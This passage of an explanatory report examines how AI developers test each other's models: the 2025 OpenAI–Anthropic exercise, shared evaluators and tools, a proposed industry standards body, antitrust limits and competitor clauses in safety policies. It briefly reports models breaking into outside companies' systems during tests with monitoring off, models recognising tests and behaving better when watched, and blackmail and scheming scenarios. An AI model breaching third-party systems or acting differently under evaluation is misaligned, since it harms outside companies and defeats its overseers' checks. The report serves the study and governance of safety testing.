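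The 2025 exercise gives some idea of how independent two developers' tests are. Each company had built many of its tests around its own models' weaknesses. OpenAI's staff had found the prompts for one of the conflicting-instruction tests by attacking particular OpenAI models, and had developed almost all the scheming scenarios against its smaller reasoning models. Anthropic had designed the blackmail scenario with Claude's known problems in mind. Tests developed this way are less likely to miss the same flaws, but they may also work less well on an unfamiliar model. If the developer's own test finds a flaw with probability 0.6 and the rival's with probability only 0.3, the pair finds it with probability 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.72, the same as when a quarter of flaws are invisible to both tests.

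A second tester is therefore most useful when it looks for something the first did not. OpenAI probably learned more from Anthropic's whistleblowing scenarios than it would have from another set of standard jailbreaks.

### Why a rival may be a poor tester

Testing gives a rival a close look at a model's weaknesses. Ehsan also points to *distillation*, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. A tester collects thousands of such outputs. The proposed 2026 agreement includes a promise not to keep data, which would help with this, though each company would have to trust the other to honour it.

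The same agreement excluded unreleased models, and the 2025 exercise covered only public ones. Testing only public models protects trade secrets but gives up much of the safety benefit, because any harm from a flaw may begin on the day of release. Rivals can already buy access to public models. Anthropic and its research partners, for example, used more than 300,000 scenarios to compare models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and found that the models often responded very differently when two principles conflicted. For public models, a formal swap mainly adds relaxed filters and the chance to correct misunderstandings before publication.

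A rival might also exaggerate faults to win customers. There is little sign that either company did so in 2025. Anthropic concluded that o3 was as well behaved as its own models or better, and OpenAI ranked Claude first on one of its tests of conflicting instructions. But honest mistakes can also make a rival look worse. Anthropic used a text-only set-up that it had designed for Claude, which almost certainly caused the clear errors that GPT-4o and o3 made in using software tools in about 6% of all transcripts. In OpenAI's jailbreak test, the automatic grader made more mistakes about the Claude models than about OpenAI's own. Staff who read the transcripts concluded that these mistakes explained most of Claude's apparent disadvantage against o3 and o4-mini, but a company that wanted its rival to look worse could have skipped that check.

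More testers also mean more false alarms. If three independent testers each wrongly report a serious fault in 10% of safe models, 27% of safe models will receive at least one false report. Someone then has to investigate, which may delay a release.

The opposite danger is that rivals go easy on each other. If a harsh report invites a harsh one in return, both companies benefit from mild ones. Ehsan warns that two dominant developers could certify each other, which would make it harder for newcomers to enter the market while doing little to make models safer. Publishing the scoring rules and any transcripts that don't contain instructions for causing harm would let outsiders check for either kind of bias.

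If a company releases a model after a rival warns it in writing of a risk, the warning is evidence that the company knew. The prospect of legal liability gives the company a reason to take the warning seriously, but also a reason to avoid receiving one. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary testing unstable, because a company that stays out has no such record to worry about. A rule that applied to every developer would remove the advantage of staying out.

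### Musk's proposal

In July 2026, Elon Musk, who controls the AI developer xAI, proposed a much larger version of the arrangement. Fortune reported that he suggested leading AI companies hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and give one another a week or two of early access to new models. The government would step in only if a company failed to address a flagged problem.

Musk returned to the idea at the All-In Summit in Los Angeles on 14 September. La Tercera's *Elon Musk propone que las grandes empresas de IA prueben los modelos*, citing CNBC, reports that under his proposal xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four" leading Chinese companies would let competitors test their models before release. He compared this to having competitors mark your homework instead of marking it yourself. He accepted that it might not be perfect but thought it would greatly improve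 the chances of finding problems.

Early access would fix the main weakness of the 2025 exercise, but even two weeks is only half the 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice suggests for most evaluations.

Under Musk's plan, companies might all run the same tests or each use their own. ABC Color's *Elon Musk llama a los gigantes de la IA a probar mutuamente* (2026) quotes him as saying that each company's safety-testing systems would assess all the others' models, which suggests the second. The difference greatly affects the calculation above. With eight companies using their own tests, a model would undergo its developer's test and seven others. If the eight tests were independent and each had a 0.6 probability of finding a given flaw, at least one would find it 99.9% of the time. If a quarter of flaws were undetectable by any of the tests, the figure could not exceed 75%. If the companies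 all ran the same tests, the later runs would find few new flaws, although they would still show whether a developer had reported its own results honestly.

The work would also grow quickly with the number of companies. If eight companies each tested the other seven's models, every round of new models would require 56 assessments. Even if the tests were fully independent, the fourth would add less than four percentage points to the chance of finding a flaw, and the eighth about a tenth of a point. Two or three rivals per model, each responsible for a different kind of risk, would provide most of the benefit with much less work.

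Responses to Musk's plan were mixed. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, called cross-testing "the smartest safety idea in months", according to Ehsan. Digi24's *Companiile americane și chineze de IA, față în față* reports that Musk thought China would probably agree too, but that xAI's rivals had not accepted the plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had instead backed Amodei's proposal to place independent evaluators inside each company. SBS reports Amodei's worry that cooperation between leading developers could break competition law. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case that four consumers brought within days over an alleged agreement to slow AI development. None of the companies Musk named seems to have adopted his plan since.

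### Sharing the tests instead

A developer can publish a test for everyone to run instead of negotiating access with each rival. Bowman and colleagues call this a "more scalable path" than direct coordination. Anthropic has released the blackmail scenarios, its automated auditor and SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can carry out a harmful task without a monitoring model noticing. OpenAI had already benefited from such openness when it based its 60-question jailbreak test of Claude on StrongREJECT, a published benchmark.

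OpenAI concluded that standard testing software would make future exercises easier, and some is already available. The UK's AI Security Institute released Inspect in 2024 as a free framework for writing a test, running it on different developers' models and scoring the answers. METR has since moved its own tests to Inspect. In October 2025 Anthropic released Petri, a tool that works much like the auditor it used in the summer exercise. A researcher describes a situation in ordinary language, one model acts it out with the model under test, and another scores the conversation. The UK institute used an early version of Petri when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5.

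Shared tools save effort but can also lead developers to miss the same failures. If every developer uses Petri with the same scenarios and scoring model, they will all miss any failure that the scoring model overlooks, and the extra tests will add little. Developers can avoid some of this by sharing the software but writing their own scenarios and using different scoring models.

#### Why developers hold research back

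Bowman and colleagues say that a significant part of companies' work on testing how models behave remains unpublished or comes out only after long delays, which leaves room for blind spots. One reason is that preparing internal software for outsiders takes staff time, and the developer gets little of the benefit. Publishing a detailed collection of jailbreaks could also help people misuse models, and Blomquist and colleagues pointed out that some safety research makes models more capable.

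Trade secrets are harder to deal with because a description of a model's weaknesses may also reveal how the model works. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what outsiders need to judge a model's risk. The companies fear that staff from independent evaluators might carry secrets to competitors, so they are probably at least as worried about a competitor's own staff.

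#### When models learn the test

Publishing a test also makes contamination more likely. Suppose a public test contains 100 jailbreak attempts, and a model resists 60% of new ones. If the model was trained on 50 of the 100 and now resists all of those, it will score 50 + 0.6 × 50 = 80% and look safer than it is. On a test of dangerous capabilities, a model that has memorised answers looks more capable, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. That may lead to unnecessary precautions, but it is usually the less harmful mistake.

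A test can become unreliable if a model recognises it, even if the model hasn't memorised the answers. In OpenAI's scheming scenarios, o3's and Opus 4's reasoning sometimes included statements that they were probably facing a test. A model trained on data that includes a famous scenario will presumably recognise it more easily, and may behave better for that reason.

Test designers can publish the method and some examples while keeping most of the questions private. A large gap between a model's scores on the public and private questions suggests that the public ones have leaked. But when a company runs a private test on a rival's model, every question passes through the rival's computers. The proposed 2026 agreement's promise not to keep data would therefore have protected the tester's questions as well as the tested company's outputs.

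## Shared outside testers and the proposed industry standards body

A developer that doesn't want a rival examining its unreleased model can use an outside evaluator, which has no competing model to sell. Few good evaluators exist, and the leading developers use many of the same ones, so the developers already pool part of their testing without having agreed to.

### Who pays, who grants access and who may publish

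Taxpayers fund two of the main testers. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is part of the British government, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the US Department of Commerce. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical blog post, CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations of leading models, many of them before release. Private firms usually charge a fee for testing. METR relies mainly on donations and has said it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, though they have given it free use of their models.

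Developers usually decide whether to give these testers access and on what terms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared eight developers in November 2025, based partly on their own survey answers.

| Developer and model | Outside testers | Deepest access | Longest access before release | Terms for publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | UK AISI, Apollo Research | Pre-release versions | Not stated | After company review |
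| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine, including UK AISI, CAISI, METR and Apollo Research | No filters or refusal training | 2–3 weeks | Free for tests of the released model, otherwise with company approval |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not named | No filters | 3–5 weeks | Company writes the reports |
| xAI, Grok 4 | Not named | No filters or refusal training | Over 5 weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | A Chinese government academy | No filters or refusal training | Not stated | Free after release |
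| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | None mentioned | – | – | – |

UK AISI and Apollo Research tested both Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Confidentiality terms limit what the testers can share about either model, but the testers keep the skills they gain. Apollo Research was presumably better at looking for deception in Claude Sonnet 4.5 because it had already looked for it in GPT-5. A developer that gives an outside tester access therefore helps train a team that its rivals also use.

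Of the eight, the institute records only Google DeepMind as paying its testers. Google DeepMind also keeps a lot of control over the results, since its staff rated how serious the testers' findings were and wrote the reports. OpenAI has the final say over what goes into its system card, the safety report it publishes with a model, but METR published its own full report on GPT-5. xAI's terms look generous, but it didn't name its testers, so nobody can ask them whether the access was as good as xAI says.

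### An evaluator's time runs out

Developers can share a test method freely, but they compete for evaluators' time. A team with 240 working days a year can complete 12 evaluations of 20 days each, the period that the EU Code of Practice treats as suitable. If eight developers each send the team four models a year, it can spend only seven and a half days on each of the 32 models. If it spends 20 days on each evaluation, it can't test 20 of them.

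Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in July 2026 that some testers were getting far less time with new models, sometimes days instead of weeks. Several testers also often have to share one access point that limits how many requests they can send.

The effects of limited time and shared access multiply. Suppose an access point allows 60 test runs an hour, day and night. A tester that has sole use of it for 15 days gets 21,600 runs, while four testers that share it for five days get 1,800 each. If a model does something dangerous once in 2,000 runs on average, the first tester is almost certain to see it, but each of the four has only a 59% chance. Together the four have a 97% chance, provided they run similar tests and tell each other what they find.

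More money would pay for more evaluators, but it wouldn't make developers give them access sooner. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that companies give access voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why test periods are short and access is limited. Sharing testers should help a little, because an evaluator with five clients risks less by offending one of them than an evaluator with only one client does. The benefit is smaller if the clients tell each other about their dealings with the evaluator.

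The tests are also becoming more expensive. EquiStamp, a private evaluation company run by Chris Canal, was asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark. To build it responsibly, Canal said, he would have to buy information about unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments also bid. Twenty such flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million. If eight developers split the bill, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000, so the benchmark is a good candidate for shared funding.

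Canal said that one frontier company had dismissed the problem, suggesting that its model could look for new flaws on the open internet instead. This would save the company money by moving the risk to the owners of the systems the model examines.

### When the test itself does the damage

OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is the clearest case of a safety test that harmed a third party. OpenAI ran the test, so there is little doubt that it was responsible. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off, that its monitoring failed to flag what the agents were doing, and that the agents had also breached a second company. Anthropic's models hacked three companies that year during tests that lacked the monitoring Anthropic uses on its public versions.

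Testers have good reason to switch safeguards off, because a filter can hide what a model can do. Four of the eight developers in the table above gave testers unfiltered access. But with the filters off, people outside the test depend entirely on those who build and monitor the test environment to keep them safe.

Outside testers don't remove this danger, and one that several developers use can spread it. In 2026, models from Meta and Google entered outside companies' systems during tests that the developers ran with Irregular, a private security firm. Under its former name, Pattern Labs, Irregular was also one of the nine testers of OpenAI's GPT-5. At least three large developers have relied on the same firm for work in which a mistake can harm others.

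Sharing an outside tester can make it less likely that any model escapes during testing, but it also means one fault can release every developer's model. Suppose five developers each need a cyber test, and every testing firm has a 5% chance of a fault in its set-up that would let a model out. If the developers use five different firms, the chance of at least one escape is about 23%, but the chance that all five models escape is negligible. If they all use one firm, the chance of any escape is only 5%, but a fault would let out all five models. The average number of escapes is 0.25 in both cases.

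The shared firm is safer if it tests the models one after another, since it can stop after the first escape, repair the fault and warn its other clients. It may also be able to spend more on containment than five small firms could. It is less safe if the tests run at the same time or the first client insists on secrecy. A fault that makes a shared tester overlook a dangerous ability is harder to catch than an escape, because no second firm gets a different result and no victim complains.

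Responsibility is also harder to assign. The developer chooses which version of the model to hand over and which safeguards to switch off, while the testing firm may have designed the environment or the task. They can agree by contract which of them pays for damage. But the companies whose systems the models entered did not sign that contract, and they need to know whom to call while the break-in is happening.

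### A financial regulator as the pattern

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a single organisation to test the most capable models before release. He based the idea on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices US brokerage firms. The firms fund it and the government supervises it. Brokers who deal with the public have to join, and FINRA can fine or expel them.

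TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* sets out the main terms. AI developers would fund the new organisation, with the US government's backing, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board. It would test models for cyber and biological dangers and for deceptive or uncontrolled behaviour. At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, passing them could become a condition of release in the US market, for open and closed models from any country. Start-ups and academic projects would be exempt. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Hassabis also wanted the organisation to be able to slow the industry down if necessary.

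Hassabis expected developers to volunteer partly because an invitation to be tested would mark them as important. That might persuade a company close to the frontier, but it gives one that competes on price little reason to join. He also didn't explain how an American organisation would make Chinese developers submit their models. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan. Amodei agreed with the aim but preferred a federal agency, like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

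The US government already had a voluntary review of its own. A June 2026 order lets developers submit models up to 30 days before release, and Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all welcomed the order. But the government hasn't said which models qualify or how it reviews them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House in September to publish the framework, partly so that Congress could use it in drafting legislation. The secrecy also hurts developers outside the scheme, because they can't copy tests they haven't seen.

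### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI discussed Hassabis's idea in private. Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, a CNN report, says that his essay prompted the talks and that the talks would continue with or without the administration. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

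Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had hoped for federal oversight, and officials had drafted an executive order to provide it, but the order stalled. 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* attributes this to opposition from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. The White House told the three companies to reach agreement within the industry before the government became involved.

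On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies were going ahead with the standards body without government oversight. Its working name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), and the companies hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. These details come from unnamed people close to the talks and may well change.

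Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* reports that SAFA would write guidelines for reporting incidents, define what developers' voluntary promises mean in practice, set qualifications for independent auditors, and support outside organisations that test models before release. The group was still debating whether SAFA should also run its own tests. Some members wanted it to because they doubted that CAISI had the resources to test frontier models thoroughly.

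If SAFA hired its own testers from METR, CAISI and the private firms, it could just move scarce people between employers. It would add capacity only if its money brought new people into the field or paid for computing power and tools that made existing testers faster. The shortlist of possible scientific advisers shows how small the field is. It included METR's founder, Beth Barnes, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. 李 notes that the group had not yet approached everyone it was considering.

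#### Funding and powers

Hassabis wanted industry to pay, but the three companies haven't published a budget for SAFA or a formula for splitting the cost. Like the joint laboratory in the earlier threshold example, SAFA may need only three funders to produce test standards and incident forms. Meta would do little harm by using them without paying.

Compliance is different, because a standard doesn't make Meta's models safer if Meta ignores it. FINRA can discipline brokers because the law requires them to be members to do business. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that SAFA's enforcement powers remain undefined. Without a similar law, SAFA could probably do no more than publish a member's failure or expel the member, and a member that finds the rules too expensive might be happy to leave. Large customers and insurers could give SAFA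 more leverage by requiring its approval.

#### Members and outsiders

The companies had not settled the membership rules by September. 李 reports that they didn't expect to include Meta or many developers of open-weight models in the first round of assessments, though SAFA's standards might still apply to those developers once their models were capable enough. A private group would probably struggle to apply its standards to a company that hadn't joined. SAFA could test a public model without permission, especially an open-weight one, but it couldn't demand early access or order fixes.

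No established news outlet seems to have reported a launch by December 2026. A delay of a few months would be normal for a new organisation with three competing founders. Until it opens, though, nobody can say whether the founders will accept a finding that delays one of their own releases.

### One auditor per company

Five days after the news about SAFA, the Trump administration published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a lighter arrangement that Meta and Nvidia were willing to join. Executives from Meta, Nvidia, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the accord isn't legally enforceable and that Microsoft's chief executive attended the event but did not sign.

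The signatories agreed to monitor their models, to have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the monitoring works, and to have both report to an independent board committee. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither provides a common auditor nor specifies a test method. The external auditor therefore has a narrower job than the organisation Hassabis proposed. The auditor checks whether a company's controls work as intended and reports to that company's board, whereas his organisation would test the models themselves and might one day keep them off the market.

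A company that chooses its own auditor can pick a lenient one, a problem that a shared auditor would avoid. Suppose a company's controls have a fault that any given auditor would report with probability 0.6. If someone else assigns the auditor, the company has a 40% chance of a clean report. If the company can sound out three auditors and hire the most lenient, the chance rises to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%, because only one of the three has to miss or excuse the fault. This assumes the auditors judge independently. Extra testers made a flaw more likely to come out in the earlier calculation about rivals' tests because all of them reported, but here they make it less likely because the company hires only the most lenient.

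SAFA's proposed qualifications for auditors would limit this kind of shopping, but the auditors may start work before those qualifications are in place. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by 31 January 2027. Six large companies will therefore be looking for auditors at about the same time, presumably among the firms whose staff are already short of time.

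In 聯合新聞網's *AI巨頭倡業界自律 專家指安全規範恐成大公司護城河*, which relays an Associated Press report, former CAISI head Conrad Stosz says the companies prefer to design their own audits and then bring in outsiders. He adds that nobody has said how much the outsiders may see. Stosz works for a laboratory that has tested systems for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so he has an interest in better access, but he also knows what access testers get now. Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than the accord by promising evaluators access similar to an employee's.

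Even a well-informed auditor can only report what it finds. In *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026), Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, says that outside testers can't change how companies behave unless there are also agreed measurements, ways to tell affected outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix what is wrong. Under the accord, a committee of the company's own board must make sure problems are fixed.

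Developers can also choose which of several overlapping commitments to sign. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere, joined six governments in signing a "Paris call" under which the companies will permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google and Meta, which both signed the White House accord, hadn't signed the Paris call.

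### Why competitors need a lawyer before they cooperate

Agreements between rivals draw scrutiny under American competition law, and Felstead (2026) explains in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* how this could affect safety work. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts automatically condemn some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up a market. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm.

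The legal risk depends heavily on the form of cooperation. It is probably small when developers share a test method, because they can still release whatever they like. The risk grows if they exchange results for unreleased models, because each then learns what its rivals are about to sell. Felstead's hard case is an agreement that everybody will pause development when a model fails a safety threshold. That could be very useful for safety, but a court could also see it as an agreement to restrict output, which the Act was meant to prevent.

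Most of SAFA's planned work falls at the safer end, because incident guidelines and auditor qualifications don't stop anyone from selling a product. A rule barring members from releasing a model until it passed SAFA's tests would be much riskier, particularly if the founders wrote the tests.

#### The missing guidelines

Until December 2024, companies had official guidance on such questions in the Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors, which described "safety zones" for agreements unlikely to harm competition. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission then withdrew the guidelines, saying they relied on outdated policy statements and hadn't kept up with the case law. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the commission's chairman, voted against the withdrawal.

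In February 2026 the two agencies opened a joint inquiry into what should replace the guidelines. AI Central reports that comments closed in May and that the agencies had not issued a replacement by the time of its post. One submission, from the research group ICLE, proposed a safe zone for research partnerships with less than 25% of the market. The safe zone would be of little use to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic if regulators counted the partners' shares together.

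Withdrawing the guidelines made it harder to predict whether safety cooperation would be found legal, though it didn't make such cooperation illegal. A cautious company may give up a lawful project to avoid years in court. Felstead suspects this may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025, although the need to protect trade secrets would explain it just as well.

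#### A lawsuit over slowing down

The class action over the alleged slowdown shows that AI companies can be sued largely on the basis of public statements. The plaintiffs, four subscribers to the companies' AI services, claim that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (by then SpaceXAI) agreed to slow development, which would make those subscriptions worth less. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports their argument that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs cite Amodei's essay of 12 September and the approving replies. They trace the coordination back to a statement the companies signed in July, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*.

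The suit concerns the pace of development, so it has little bearing on whether shared testing is legal. The defendants could also argue that endorsing an essay doesn't mean they made an agreement with each other. But general counsels who read the complaint will probably want to attend future safety meetings.

Amodei had asked the government for a "narrow waiver" covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that developers could begin without waiting for an exemption or new legislation. They may both be right. Developers can publish tests and hire auditors without a waiver, but Amodei also wants to coordinate the pace of the whole industry, which may require one.

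Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* suggests that the White House accord may serve as the antitrust waiver, because its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord makes a federal case against such meetings less likely, but a voluntary document can't amend the Sherman Act, and private plaintiffs can sue even if the White House supports the meetings.

#### What Congress and the agencies could change

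Felstead describes two laws that Congress could build on. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the actual harm instead of three times that amount. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so Felstead proposes adding a narrow, temporary exception for pauses tied to a specific danger. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies from competition law when they exchange information about cyber threats, and Congress could do the same for information about dangerous AI models.

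Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have put forward a bill on competition law and AI safety cooperation. The effect of any such bill depends heavily on whether it protects only shared tests and information or also agreements to hold back a model. The narrower protection would be enough for most of what SAFA plans to do. Only the broader protection would help with a joint pause, but it would be much easier to abuse.

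The agencies could act sooner by issuing new guidelines with a safe zone for safety research. Developers can also jointly ask the Department of Justice for its view of a specific plan, through a procedure called a business review. This is slower for the companies, but SAFA's founders could do it before SAFA opens.

### Whether shared standards protect large firms

AI Central complains that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model may pass it. It makes a similar complaint about Glasswing, a consortium that Anthropic runs. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, said safety rules could be a "moat" around the largest companies, because they can most easily afford the staff and computing power and because a reputation for safety helps them attract investors and chips. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared Amodei's plan for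 a coordinated slowdown to a club that writes its membership rules before announcing the guest list.

The commercial motive is plausible. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, that open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. With a lead that short, closed developers would benefit greatly from a standard that delayed an open-weight rival by two extra months. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told the same outlet that he thinks many of the companies' safety views are "very genuinely held" but that they also have a conflict of interest.

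Under the rule of reason, a court can accept that the founders of a standard honestly fear disaster and still find that the standard harms competition more than it helps.

Hassabis's plan addresses part of the charge by exempting start-ups and giving independent experts most of the seats on the board. These measures do less for Meta or a large Chinese developer, which would be too big for the exemption. Felstead replies that developers could share safety methods and still compete on everything else, and he doesn't ask for AI companies to escape scrutiny. Shared tests can also help start-ups, which are better off downloading a good set than designing every test themselves.

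The fee structure could determine whether small developers can afford to join. Suppose a standards organisation costs 60 a year and has four members, three with revenue of 1,000 each and one with revenue of 10. An equal fee of 15 would exceed the small member's entire revenue. If members pay in proportion to revenue, the small one owes about 0.2 and the others just under 20 each. FINRA already bases part of its fees on revenue, so the idea would be familiar to SAFA's founders.

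The standards body could also publish its thresholds and test outsiders on the same terms as members. A rival that failed could then show the test to a court or a customer and dispute it. But the body would probably have to keep many of the questions private so they don't end up in training data. Outsiders would then have to trust the people who wrote the questions, so it would be better if those people didn't work for Google, OpenAI or Anthropic.

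## Company safety policies that depend on what rivals do

A standards body founded by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't make Meta or a Chinese developer follow its rules, so a member that accepts strict rules may lose customers to a company that doesn't. Some developers already allow for this in their safety policies with a *competitor clause*, which makes their requirements depend on what rivals do. Most of these clauses let a developer lower its safeguards if a rival is careless, but some require it to raise them if rivals are careful.

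Clauses that depend on what rivals do are almost as old as the safety policies themselves. METR, which helped devise the policies in 2023, suggested that a careful company could allow itself to continue its work if others rushed ahead. The company would then have to tell its employees, board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe.

### OpenAI's four conditions

OpenAI described its clause in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Four conditions apply:

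- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the risk landscape has changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge that it is making an adjustment.
- It must find that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

OpenAI doesn't say what the safeguards must be more protective than, but presumably it means the rival's. Suppose the rival's filters stop 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 90%. This condition alone would let OpenAI go down to 51%. Another developer with the same clause could do the same, but neither could go below 50%. The condition stops careful developers from undercutting each other, but it lets the least careful one set the level for everybody. The limit on overall risk should prevent most of that drop. However, OpenAI's own staff would decide which increases in risk are "meaningful",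 and the company doesn't mention any outside check on their decision.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have used the clause. It would have to announce an adjustment, so the absence of an announcement is fairly good evidence that it hasn't made one. It also strengthened its safeguards for GPT-6 Astra.

In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document for regulators, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its duties under California law and the EU Code of Practice. Under this framework, OpenAI doesn't release a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable unless it adds safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk. The rules on accepting and reducing risk contain no exception for what rivals do. But OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, so that framework's competitor clause presumably stayed in force. A company that wanted to use such a clause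 in Europe would still have to convince the AI Office, which reportedly accepts such arguments only in exceptional circumstances.

OpenAI has been rewriting the Preparedness Framework since August 2026. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A rival that skips such monitoring could serve roughly 120 customers with the computing power OpenAI needs for 100, so invoking a competitor clause becomes more tempting as safeguards become more expensive. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the new framework by December 2026, and it is unclear whether it will keep the clause.

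### Anthropic's new starting point

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It promised to pause if it couldn't put the necessary safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that this version already allowed an exception, but only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. Version 2 widened the exception to cover any rival that was passing one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then lower its own safeguards, but it would also press the US government to regulate.

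Under its old safety policy, Anthropic started from strong safeguards and could weaken them if rivals didn't match them. Since version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026, the company has started from weaker safeguards and promised stronger ones only if rivals adopt them too or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 in July, attributes the change to a collective action problem. The total risk depends on all developers. If one company pauses while the others continue, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the company that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this hasn't happened yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

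Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons when it announced version 3.0. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests it could run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't prove to others that the risk was high. Governments had moved slowly, and some future safeguards might be impossible for a single company. The research organisation RAND had judged that its highest security standard, meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable hackers, was "currently not possible".

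Anthropic now lists its own plans next to its recommendations for the whole industry. The two are nearly the same in some cases, such as models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. For these models, Anthropic would keep at least its existing safeguards, which it expects to meet the industry standard. The two differ more for models that could help a well-funded team invent new weapons. Anthropic would extend its existing safeguards to more uses and share advice with policymakers. For the industry, it recommends that developers make a strong argument that even such a team wouldn't become significantly more dangerous, which would probably require security against many state-backed hackers.

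### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy covers three situations in which Anthropic's duties depend on its competitors. The last row of the table covers all other situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
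| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | To match or exceed those competitors' overall protection for its own highly capable models | Yes |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | No |
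| Any other situation, such as one careless competitor among several careful ones | Nothing that depends on competitors | No |

Anthropic's duty to delay applies only to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible cause of much of the increase. Anthropic clarified in version 3.4 that AI tools don't meet the second test if they only make up for a slowdown elsewhere. A model that could help design a new biological weapon but couldn't automate research would not trigger a competitor-related duty to delay.

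The promise to use a lead for safety resembles the earlier race example, in which the leading team could be only as safe as its lead allowed. A company six months ahead could spend some of that time on precautions, but the promise would not require a company level with its rivals to do so.

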